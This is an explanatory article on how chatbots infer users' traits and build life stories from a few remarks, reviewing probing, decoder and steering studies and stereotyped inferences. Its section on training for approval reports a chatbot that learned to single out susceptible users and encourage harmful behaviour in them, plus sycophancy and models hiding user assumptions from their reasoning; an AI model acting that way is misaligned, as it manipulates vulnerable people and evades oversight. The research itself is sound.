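# How language models construct life stories about their users from a few conversational cues

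## What does it mean for a chatbot to construct a life story about its user?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. People tell chatbots about their work, health, families and plans, and the replies often depend on more than what the person wrote. A chatbot constructs a life story about its user when it joins a few remarks into a connected account of that person's past, present difficulties, character and likely future. Part of the account may come straight from the user, part may be a reasonable guess, and the rest may have no basis in the conversation.

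### Language models and the people behind texts

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The persona selection model*, a short post from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the trained network to a very sophisticated autocomplete. To make a chatbot, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's part. Further training makes the model more likely to produce replies that people judge helpful.

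Texts come from people, and knowing who is writing helps a great deal in predicting what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, the longer article behind Anthropic's post, point out that continuing a forum thread means simulating its participants, including their goals, personalities and writing styles.

Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and is unsigned. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small language model on them. He then fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the fifth token of new articles. The classifier identified the author's type 98 percent of the time.

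An ideal reader could do little better. Suppose each token is one proposition, and the two sets are large, equal in size and free of overlap. Then an ideal reader misclassifies only those O-type articles whose first five propositions all come from the same set. These make up 1/16 of O-type articles, or 1/48 of all articles, so the ideal reader is right 97.9 percent of the time. The information also affected what the model wrote. When Andreas set the model's internal state to its average over A-type articles, the model produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

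Real text is messier, as Andreas acknowledges. His paper opens with a passage from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that no coherent author would have written. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that they ate it throughout childhood because she always made it.

A chatbot writes the assistant's lines, so the user is not the author of the text it produces, but a good reply still depends on who is asking. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Transluce, gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro. If the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the model answers as if the user were in Japan.

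Researchers call the representation behind such answers a user model. It is the picture of the user that a language model forms in its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress that they extract the model's "beliefs" about the user, which may be wrong. Words like "belief" and "assumption" are shorthand in this literature, and using them does not imply that a model has a mind.

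### An invented example

In a made-up exchange, a student writes to a chatbot, "I've decided to leave my course. I've been putting off telling my parents for three weeks. How should I bring it up?" The chatbot answers, "No wonder you're dreading this. Growing up with strict parents taught you to push through everything, and that's how you ended up burned out. Tell them you need time to heal. A year from now you'll see this as the point where your recovery began."

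The answer is kind and contains a little advice, but it also contains a life story, most of which the student never supplied. A detail about a user is *stated* if the user said it, *inferred* if the user's words make it likely, and *invented* if nothing the user said supports it.

| Detail | Standing | Basis in the student's message |
|---|---|---|
| The parents do not yet know | Stated | The student has been putting off telling them |
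| The student dreads the conversation | Inferred | Three weeks of delay make it likely, though the parents might just be travelling |
| The parents are strict | Invented | None; people also delay bad news to gentle parents, ill parents and parents who paid the fees |
| The student is burned out | Invented | None; people leave courses over money, boredom or a job offer |
| The strict upbringing led to the burnout | Invented | None; it links two invented details |
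| A recovery is coming | Invented | None; it presupposes the burnout |

*CHARM*, by Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, introduces its system for extracting personal facts from conversations with the example of someone who complains about a trip to London and is glad to be home "finishing the masts on my galleon". The speaker states that they visited London, but the reader has to infer that they build model ships as a hobby. This is about as safe as an inference can be, because hardly anyone owns a full-sized galleon.

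Burnout may well be more common among people leaving a course than among students in general. If so, the message raises the chance of burnout somewhat. But an increase from, say, 10 percent to 25 percent does not make burnout likely, and a reply that presents it as fact has still invented it. The line between inference and invention is not sharp, and a cautious reader will classify some details differently from a generous one.

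The labels describe grounding, meaning how well the user's words support a claim, not whether the claim is true. For example, the student's parents may in fact be strict, and the student may have lied about the course.

### Why a story claims more than a list

Psychologists use the term narrative identity for a person's internal, evolving life story, which connects a reconstructed past with an imagined future and gives the life some degree of unity and purpose (McAdams and McLean, *Narrative Identity*, 2013). Their review describes two kinds of coherence in such stories. Causal coherence is a convincing account of how early events led to later ones, and thematic coherence is a theme running through the whole life. The chatbot's answer has both, since it traces burnout to strict parents and uses "pushing through" as its theme. It also has what McAdams and McLean call a redemption sequence,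 in which a bad stretch of life gives way to a good outcome. That plot is common in human writing, so a model's training data contains many examples of it.

McAdams's Life Story Interview suggests how much someone would need to know to tell such a story properly. *GuideLLM* (2025) adapts it for a chatbot that asks people for their stories instead of supplying them. The interview covers the chapters of a life, key scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point, challenges including health, loss and regret, and the chapter that comes next. The student's three sentences contain perhaps one turning point, but the answer filled in a childhood, a low point, a health problem and the next chapter.

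A list of attributes is a much smaller claim than a life story. Each item in "student, leaving a course, parents not yet told" can be right or wrong on its own. Researchers who want a language model to imitate a particular person already treat the two differently. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces the usual demographic variables with an autobiographical backstory, because a backstory includes upbringing, relationships and major events, and how they fit together over time.

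Each extra claim makes the whole story less likely to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of students who send this message have strict parents, that 40 percent of those are burned out, that the upbringing was the cause in half of those cases, and that half of that last group will feel recovered within a year. Then the whole story is true of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 4 percent, of the students who receive it, even though each piece sounds fairly plausible on its own. The causal links can also be wrong when every separate fact is right. For example, a student with strict parents may have burned out because of a night job.

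### Activations, memory and words

A story about a user can exist in the model's activations during a chat, in a saved memory, or in what the model tells the user. The story in one of these places can easily differ from the story in another.

A model's activations can hold information that never appears in its output. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The model encoded the user's age internally but was poor at acknowledging that age or acting on it. In the Eiffel Tower case, the information does shape the answer, but the chatbot gives an exchange rate without saying it has assumed the user is in France. In these experiments, researchers have read attributes such as age and nationality from the activations. Whether activations ever hold a connected story, with causes and an ending, is an open question.

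Persistent memory is information about a user that a chatbot keeps and uses in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories that 80 volunteers donated. For 96 percent of the entries, they found no request from the user to save anything. About half the entries held psychological information, and one recorded a fear of failure, particularly over big career decisions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report a similar figure, over 95 percent, for users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams looked for requests by matching phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed unusually worded ones, but those could hardly account for percentages this high.

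Zaman and Hoque also illustrate how a chatbot's saved memory can differ from its reply. In a fictional example modelled on their data, a user mentions their age, job and a cognitive symptom. The chatbot draws no sensitive conclusion in its reply, but it saves all three facts for future chats.

A model can also write details about a user that reflect little of what it has inferred about them. Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user, hoping to learn from the main character what the models had inferred from the earlier conversation. The character was almost always female because the request itself biased the result, so the story was a poor guide to what the models had inferred.

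The same biography could therefore appear in different forms. The chatbot might give plain advice on wording while storing "has strict parents, recovering from burnout" in its memory. Or it might suggest that the student break the news by letter, from a safe distance, without saying why.

### The case for making assumptions

Chatbots need to make some assumptions about their users. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, start from the observation that people in conversation constantly make assumptions about what the other person wants. A friend who asks "did I mess up?" may want an honest verdict or comfort, and whoever answers has to choose. *Language Models Model Us*, a write-up of experiments with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, gives the example that an explanation of gravity for an eight-year-old should differ from one for a postgraduate.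 A chatbot that assumed nothing about the student could not even presume that they wanted help with wording, so it would have to ask them many questions before helping.

People may want different things from a chatbot than from a friend. Cheng and colleagues found that people expected more objective and informative answers from an AI than from another human, even when the questions were identical. A guess that would be tactful from a friend can therefore be the wrong one for a chatbot to make.

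It is therefore useful to ask which assumptions are supported by what the user said, which the user can see, and which the user can correct. For part of this, Choi and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that personalized behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The euro answer easily meets this test. "Strict parents" fails if the parents are not strict, since a fully informed student would know that. The rule is less useful for the promised recovery, because nobody is fully informed about next year and a hopeful forecast is pleasant to endorse even when nothing supports it.

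The florid answer makes its assumptions about the student easier to see than a more restrained one might. A student who reads "strict parents" can reply that their parents are lovely, but one who gets the unexplained suggestion of a letter has no stated assumption to object to.

### What researchers have measured

Most of the research concerns single attributes. Cheng and colleagues say that earlier work on how models adapt to unstated traits was almost entirely about demographics, such as gender and age. *Language Models Model Us* used demographics because existing datasets paired people's writing with their demographic details, even though the experimenters thought personality and beliefs mattered more. Holmov and colleagues cover 13 attributes, including some about the user's intent and style of interaction, and measure each with its own multiple-choice questions. In one demonstration,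 however, altering the model's internal picture of the user changed the protagonist of a story it wrote.

To find out what a model had inferred from real conversations, Choi and colleagues asked it to write a realistic obituary of the user. An obituary covers a whole life, so they came close to measuring a life story, but they scored the obituary for gender.

The closest thing to direct evidence on sparse cues comes from Cheng and colleagues, who asked models to describe the three most likely versions of the person behind a message. Given a question about staying friends while living a different lifestyle, Google's Gemini produced "The Growth-Oriented but Anxious Reconciler", a man proud of his new life and worried about it. Annotators rated such sketches fairly accurate, with OpenAI's GPT-4o averaging 4.3 out of 5. But the annotators had not written the messages, so they could judge only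 whether a sketch was plausible. Quite different characters can also fit the same message. When annotators chose among the sketches each model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, they picked the first more often than the 33 percent expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant for only two models.

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) had models generate life-story interviews from detailed psychometric profiles of real people. Other models then scored personality from the interviews alone, and their scores correlated with the original profiles at 0.75. This is good evidence that a model can convey a given personality through a long narrative. But these models started with detailed profiles, and a user who asks one question about their parents provides nothing comparable.

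None of these studies took a few remarks from a real chat, recorded the full story a model built from them, and compared it with the person's life. Accuracy on single attributes is a weak substitute. From dating-profile essays of about 300 words, GPT-3.5 identified gender correctly 86 percent of the time, education 79 percent and ethnicity 82 percent. If the errors were independent, it would get all three right for about 56 percent of writers, even though each attribute has only a few possible values. The researchers had no correct answers to check against for questions such as why someone left a course or how they will feel about it in a year.

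## How does a model form a picture of its user from a few remarks?

Within a single conversation, a language model infers anything it learns about the user, such as the student who is leaving a course, in the same computation that predicts the next word. It has no separate component for recording information about the user.

### From remarks to activations

The network turns each token of the conversation into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a few dozen layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, so a vector near the end of the conversation can carry information from all of it. When the model starts its reply to the student, the vector at the last position can reflect "my course", "my parents" and "three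 weeks" together. The model computes the first word of the reply from that vector, then repeats the process for each further word. The earlier tokens stay available throughout, so a remark in the first message can affect the tenth answer.

A model learns to draw inferences from a user's remarks by training on text. People who write about leaving a course and dread telling their parents are mostly young, and the model learns this pattern without anyone programming it.

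Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how far such cues move the activations. They had GPT-4o write matched dialogues that covered the same topics and ended with the same request for five film recommendations. One version contained five cues to a race, gender or age group, such as a food or a hobby, and the other had neutral remarks in their place. Neither version named the group. For each pair, they subtracted one set of activations from the other at the last token of the request:

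ΔA = A(cued) − A(neutral)

The longer this difference vector was, relative to the activations for the request alone, the more the recommended films tended to change. The correlation across the 50 pairs in a condition was as high as 0.87, but it was weak where the cues had no effect on the films. For example, cues that the user was white did not significantly change the recommendations in any of the five models, while cues that the user was Black or a child did in all five.

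A life story needs several cues at once, so Yan and colleagues also mixed two kinds in one dialogue. The combined difference vector was roughly a weighted sum of the two separate ones. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give weights of 1. The two-part sum scored 0.65 on average across models, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, compared with 0.44 for a single cue's vector. But with both cues present, the films changed 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the two separate changes.

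A sum of parts looks more like a list than a story, and the result gives no evidence that a model connects one cue to another as cause and effect. On the same scale, about a third of the combined vector remained unexplained, which could be due to an interaction between the cues or just noise.

It is also unclear whether the difference vector represents a kind of person. A user who keeps mentioning playground games may get children's films because the model represents the user as a child, or because the conversation is about playgrounds. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish these explanations. They found that removing the race-related direction from one model's activations reduced the share of films that matched racial stereotypes, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. This shows that the vector affects which films the model suggests, but it could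 do so under either explanation.

### Reading traits with probes

An earlier experiment had looked for the user in the activations more directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, using probes. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read an attribute from a model's activations. Theirs had the form

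p = σ(θ · x)

where x is the vector of 5,120 activations, θ is a set of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. One probe might separate older adults from every other age group. Because a linear probe can only weight the numbers and add them up, it has little capacity to work out someone's age for itself. If it succeeds, the information must already be there in a simple form.

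Chen and colleagues could not find a suitable set of real chats with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 13,900 conversations. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) to each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at its last token. On conversations not used in training, the probes were 98 percent accurate for age, 94 for gender, 96 for education and 97 for socioeconomic status. Accuracy generally rose in the later layers, which suggests that the probes were detecting something the model had computed and not merely the user's wording.

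These figures make the results look better than they are, because a chatbot told to play a wealthy man will probably make his wealth obvious, and the test conversations came from the same source as the training conversations.

The second half of the experiment is more convincing. Chen and colleagues changed the model's picture of the user by adding a probe's direction to the activations, a technique called steering. They used 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each under opposite settings. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the settings correctly 93 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some effects were strange. The unaltered chatbot mentioned both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it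 answered that there were no direct flights.

The team then showed users these readings on a dashboard. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found similar linear directions for the same four attributes in several open models, and further evidence that these directions influence the models' answers.

However, the labels used to train these probes record who the user is, or who the role-player was told to be. If a model misclassifies a man as a woman, a probe that correctly reads "woman" from the activations is scored as wrong. To study the model's picture of the user, researchers need a way to identify that picture when it differs from the truth.

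### What the answers give away

Choi and colleagues at Transluce study a model's picture of its user through what they call revealed beliefs. These are the assumptions about the user that show in the model's answers, regardless of its output when asked directly. The researchers continue a conversation with follow-up questions whose answers depend on an attribute of the user, such as their country. For example, they might ask, "Where can I renew my driver's license?" If the model names a renewal centre in Tokyo, it is assuming that the user lives in Japan.

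A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each answer and picks which value of the attribute it presupposes, with "none of the above" among the options. The researchers repeat this step with the options in different orders, because language models tend to favour certain positions, and average the resulting probabilities. If most of the probability falls on Japan, they treat Japan as the first model's revealed belief about the user.

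A follow-up question meant to detect a model's assumption about the user can create that assumption. Even without any information about the user, the models tended to answer as if the user were in the United States. Choi and colleagues therefore kept an example in their synthetic data only if the information about the user made the correct value more probable than it was without that information.

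Real conversations were harder. The researchers used PRISM, a dataset of chats with people who had also filled in a demographic survey. One man asked how to earn extra money to pay off credit card debt, and then how to stop overspending when he lacked the willpower. Neither question gives much indication of his gender. To find out what Llama-3.1-8B assumed about the user, the researchers asked it to write his obituary and, separately, a Wikipedia infobox, the panel of basic facts beside a biography. Both requests make the model supply a name, a gender and whatever else the format calls for, with very little information to go on.

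These requests were less biased than the one for a story, which nearly always produced a woman. As a sensible precaution, Choi and colleagues kept a conversation only if both requests gave the same gender, but two documents can agree because they share a bias. The team found no usable prompts for other attributes or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, so the best available method for finding out what a model assumes about a real user worked only for gender in one small model.

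### Turning activations into answers

Revealed beliefs are inferred from the model's behaviour. To read the same information from its activations, Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's internal state. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this approach and named it LatentQA. A researcher can ask the decoder, "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" instead of training a new probe for each attribute.

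Each of the decoder's training examples starts with an instruction that tells the model something about the user, for instance that they exercise a few times a month. The user then asks how many calories to eat per day. If the model's answer reveals the right assumption about the user, the example stays in the dataset. Choi and colleagues record the model's activations over the user's question but not the instruction, so that the decoder cannot simply read off the sentence about exercise. Other language models write questions and answers about what the model's picture of the user should contain. The decoder begins as a copy of the model under study, receives the activations in place of ordinary input, and learns to give the right answers. The researchers held back six of the dataset's 80 attributes, including gender, to see whether the decoder could handle attributes it had not trained on.

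The researchers set two tests. In the reading test, the decoder's answer should match the model's revealed belief. In the control test, they adjust the activations until the decoder's answer changes, say from female to male, and put the altered activations back into the model. If the decoder has found something the model uses, the model's answers should change too. The control test is needed because a decoder could pass the reading test by picking up on something that merely accompanies the assumption.

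On the real PRISM conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched users' stated gender 61 percent of the time, and asking the model directly gave 56 percent. Neither result is impressive, since random guessing would be right about half the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73 percent of the time, as one would want from a tool meant to report what the model assumes. It also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. This supports the worry about earlier probes, although the decoder was still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

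The result of the control test depended on how many layers of the network the decoder read. A decoder that read one middle layer could often identify the user's attributes well enough, but changing its answer had little effect on the model's behaviour. A decoder that read every layer could steer the model for most of the attribute values tested. Choi and colleagues also found 14 neurons that pushed the model towards "France" as the user's country, and turned them up directly, without using the decoder. The model became more likely to write France in the infobox. The decoder's answers also shifted towards France even though it had not been trained on such edits, which is good evidence that it was reading something real in the model.

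### What models say when someone asks

For Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder matched the user's stated gender in 47 percent of cases. The model's answers matched it in 26 percent of cases when the question was open, such as "What gender do you think I am?", and in 6 percent when it was multiple-choice.

The comparison makes the decoder look better than it is, because 47 percent is about what a coin toss would achieve. The score also measures whether the decoder is right about the user, so a decoder that faithfully reported the model's wrong guesses would score lower. The 6 percent is too far below chance to result from ignorance, so the model must have been choosing answers that fit hardly any of the users. Choi and colleagues point out that gender is more controversial to state than other attributes, and training may well have taught the model to avoid guessing it. They suggest that asking may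 become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

Much stronger models also rarely state their assumptions about the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the name, email address and job of a supposed user, then set them tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. When the supposed user was a well-known AI figure, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. In the main experiment, the models mentioned recognising the user in their written reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84 percent.

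Askell's name lowered this confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families. Older models often mentioned who she was. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 percent of its reasoning and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, in 64 percent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent, but their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63 percent.

These models were told who the user was and did not have to infer it from a few remarks, and the average effects were small. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the person, it recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 percent of the famous users, but it seldom mentioned what it knew about them while doing other tasks. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to check for assumptions about users would therefore miss most of those assumptions.

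Asking a model about its user seems to work better when the question is about what the user wants. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to describe the person behind a message, the models did so readily, and for messages about personal dilemmas and conflicts, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". To check whether models form such descriptions only when asked, the team had models score each message on nine scales, such as how much the user wants emotional support. They then trained probes to predict the scores from Llama's activations while it read only the message. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probes explained 64 percent of the variation in the scores on average, and 91 percent for emotional support.

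So the information was present before anyone asked for it. However, many of these probes predicted scores that GPT-4o or Gemini had given, and they did nearly as well as probes for Llama's own scores. Llama's activations are unlikely to contain Gemini's assumptions, so the probes must partly be picking up features of the message that any capable model would detect, such as distressed wording. Steering along the probes' directions changed how much the model validated the user, which is stronger evidence that those directions affect the answer. But Cheng and colleagues say this does not establish that a unique internal state holds the assumption.

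### Writing a belief into the model

Belief Self-Distillation, the method of Holmov and colleagues, tries to isolate the user model by passing it through a narrow channel. It uses two copies of the same language model, a teacher and a student. The teacher reads a conversation. The student sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high, and has to give the answer the model would have given after reading the conversation. Its only source of information is a short vector from the teacher:

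v = A h

Here h is the teacher's activation vector at the end of the conversation, with 4,096 numbers, and A is a matrix that compresses it into the user vector v, with 128. A second matrix, B, expands v again and adds it to the student's activations:

h′ = h_student + B v

Both copies of the language model stay fixed. Training adjusts only A and B, so as to minimise

L = E [ D_KL( b ‖ b̂ ) ]

In this loss function, b is the model's probability distribution over the possible answers given the conversation, b̂ is the student's distribution, and E is the average over conversations and attributes. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly b̂ approximates b. It is the sum of b × ln(b / b̂) over the possible answers, and it is zero when b and b̂ are identical.

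Suppose the model, after reading a conversation, gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to low, middle and high income. A student with no information might give each a probability of one third, a divergence of about 0.30 from the model. If the user vector v shifts the student's probabilities to 0.25, 0.65 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.01. Because the student never sees the conversation, it can improve only if v carries what the model has inferred.

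The training data included about 27,000 real chats and some 31,000 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. The real chats matter because Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial cues fail on ordinary conversations. They added remarks such as "I don't have much money" to the start of unrelated requests and trained probes on these prompts. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 out of 1 on more examples of the same kind, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score 0.34. This casts some doubt on earlier probing work, including the near-perfect scores on role-played chats. A model's activations may be quite different when it is told a fact about the user than when it picks up the fact in passing.

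To test whether the user vector affects the model's answers, researchers computed the difference between the average vectors for two groups, such as users the model classified as men and users it classified as women. Adding this difference to Llama-3.1-8B's activations flipped 78 percent of its answers about the user. Adding a vector of the same size based on the raw activations flipped 21 percent, and adding a random vector flipped 13 percent.

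The method worked less well on other models. On Qwen3-8B, the user vector flipped 51 percent of answers, compared with 38 percent for the raw activations and 27 percent for a random push. On OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 44, 21 and 15 percent, respectively.

When the team changed one attribute in Llama's picture of a user, an average of 37 percent of the model's answers about the other 12 attributes flipped too. An edit meant to change only the user's gender would thus also change about four other answers. The method may be imprecise, or the model's assumptions may be linked, so that when it pictures a user as richer, it also pictures them as better educated and more trusting. Linked assumptions would be closer to a life story than a list of separate traits would be. We can't tell from the average which explanation is right, but we might be able to by looking at which attributes change together.

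Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the user's apparent intent in this way changes how often the model refuses harmful requests.

### One user model or several?

In the user vectors that Holmov and colleagues extracted, only about 20 percent of a typical vector was specific to the user, and the rest was common to everyone. When the team decoded the common part, all three models gave a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral user with harmless intentions, though only the harmless intentions came with high confidence. A few remarks therefore seem to adjust a default picture that the model already has. The researchers think this default probably reflects the chats they used, so different chats might produce a different average user.

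Llama-3.1-8B, one of these three models, was also among the models that wrote about a woman nearly every time Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user. Its default user is thus male in multiple-choice answers and female in fiction. It is hard to say which of these, if either, the model really assumes. It may just have a loose set of associations that each kind of request draws on differently.

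The two teams also define a belief differently. Choi and colleagues mean what the model's answers presuppose, while Holmov and colleagues mean the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the user, the same method that scored 6 percent on gender with Llama-3.1-70B. Their smaller models seldom refused to answer, and their answers were fairly stable when the wording and order of the options changed. But stable answers to a direct question can still differ from the assumptions that shape the model's advice.

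Choi and colleagues acknowledge that other representations might also pass both of their tests, and they doubt that a "true" representation of the user is even well defined. They settle for one that predicts the model's behaviour, including its behaviour after deliberate changes. This is enough to show that something in the activations encodes assumptions about the user and affects the answers.

Every result on activations in this line of work comes from models with published weights, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters and at most 70 billion. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the leading commercial chatbots, which are far more capable and may represent users in more detail. The researchers also chose most of the attributes beforehand. The 13 in Belief Self-Distillation include emotional state, with "stressed" as an option, so the method could detect that the student in the invented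 example seems stressed. None of the 13 covers strict parents or their role in causing the stress. Researchers could ask about such things using a decoder that takes questions in ordinary language, but Choi and colleagues tested theirs on attributes like gender, country and occupation.

### Why training on approval may strengthen the picture

Even when a model is trained only to predict text, it helps to represent the people who wrote it. Chatbots are then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Choi and colleagues argue that this rewards a chatbot for working out who it is talking to, because an accurate picture of the user helps it write higher-scoring replies. Some of those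 replies score better because they suit the reader, and others because they exploit what the reader fails to notice or likes to hear.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for one case, agreement with a user's false belief. They include beliefs that the user only implies, through tone or the way they frame a question, and beliefs that emerge over several messages. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of reply y to prompt x is

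π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

where π_base is the original probability, r is the reward, β is how hard the training pushes for reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 30 percent of the original model's replies endorse the user's false belief. Suppose also that raters like agreement, so that endorsing replies earn a reward of 1 and correcting replies earn 0. With β at 1, the share of endorsing replies rises to 54 percent. With β at 2, it rises to 76 percent. A modest preference among raters can thus become a strong habit in the chatbot.

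The shift is also larger when the original model's replies were more evenly split between endorsing and correcting the user. It is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original share of endorsing replies, so it almost vanishes when the model nearly always corrects the user or nearly always agrees. Raters' preferences would therefore have little effect on replies about the capital of Australia if the model already gives the right answer reliably. They could have much more influence on replies about whether a student's parents are to blame for something, because the model has no independent information about that.

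To agree with a belief that the user only implies, a language model needs some sensitivity to what the user believes, which a user model could provide. Shapira and colleagues do not go as far as inferring a user model. Their result concerns agreement, and it holds however the language model detects the belief.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked questions about politics, and the chatbot learned to infer their opinions from the questions and agree with them strongly. In another, users talked to it as a therapist about problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Most rated good advice highly, but a minority gave better ratings when the chatbot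 encouraged them to give in. This minority's background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence.

The chatbot learned to tell susceptible users from the rest. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, it encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave the others appropriate advice. No one had told it to classify users. It learned to do so from hints in the descriptions because treating the two groups differently earned it higher ratings.

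Williams and colleagues had a language model write the hints, so the hints may have been easier to spot than anything a real person would let slip. The results, which concern the chatbot's replies, show that training on approval can make a model act on small cues about its user, but the model may have been able to detect those cues before the training. Testing whether the model's internal picture of the user also becomes sharper would require running probes or a decoder on the same model before and after the training.

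## Which backgrounds and struggles does a model supply when facts are missing?

When a model fills in a detail that a user hasn't given, it relies on patterns in its training text, and some of those patterns are stereotypes. For example, it might guess a user's ethnicity because they like miso soup, or guess where a student grew up because they are failing a class.

### Identity from food and hobbies

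Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how much a user's tastes change what a model assumes about that user. They used three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user says hello, then asks for advice six times. For example, the user might say that miso soup is their favourite food and ask what else to try, or ask what to tell friends who joke about them being lazy.

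The experiment covers 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The researchers used 141 social science articles and an existing test of bias to collect 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits linked to 12 of the groups. They found none for the 13th, non-binary people.

In 250 of the conversations, the user states no identity and mentions only neutral things such as bread and water. In 3,000, the user states no identity but mentions only things from one group's list. In 3,250, the user states an identity and mentions only neutral things. In the remaining 7,500, the user states one identity and mentions things from another group's list, as when a man says he is keen on clothing design.

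At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked a direct question, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests whose answers depend on the same attribute. These requests resemble the follow-up questions that Choi and colleagues used to find revealed beliefs. The team also trained probes on the activations from users' introductions, with "no information" as one of the classes.

When users had not stated an identity, the models almost never named the stereotyped group in reply to the direct question. The highest rate for any model and group was 2.4 percent. The other measures changed much more, as results for two of the groups show. The first number in each cell is for neutral topics, and the second for stereotyped ones.

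| Model and topics | Probe assigns the group | Indirect answers name the group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Asian | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Llama, Asian | 0% → 24.6% | 2.1% → 25.8% |
| OLMo, Asian | 0% → 0% | 2.9% → 4.5% |
| Gemma, Hispanic | 0% → 89.0% | 0% → 1.1% |
| Llama, Hispanic | 0% → 53.8% | 0% → 34.3% |
| OLMo, Hispanic | 0% → 5.4% | 0% → 0.6% |

In one conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, the user asked Llama for a story about "me" at a festival from "my culture". Llama wrote about the smell of Korean street food and the sound of K-pop. The request pushes the model to pick a culture, but Llama could have asked which one the user meant.

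Gemma's activations changed the most, yet its answers hardly ever named the user's group. The count was low partly because the researchers included only explicit mentions. They noticed that Gemma sometimes wrote about Lunar New Year for users who had said they were Asian, without using the word "Asian".

Some of this may not be stereotyping, because members of the group really do prefer some of the items on the lists. Suppose that 6 percent of users are Asian, and that each of the six topics is 1.5 times as common among Asian users as among others. If the topics are independent, a user who brings up all six has about a 42 percent chance of being Asian. If each topic is five times as common, the chance is above 99 percent. Real tastes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but six clues are still a lot of evidence. Neplenbroek and colleagues think the model should stay neutral anyway.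 Their case is strongest for requests like the one about soup, where the model can suggest other soups without inferring the user's race.

OLMo sometimes supplied a race when the conversation contained no clue about it. After conversations on neutral topics, about 31 percent of its answers to the indirect questions about race named Black people and no other group. The figure was still 27 percent when users had said they were white.

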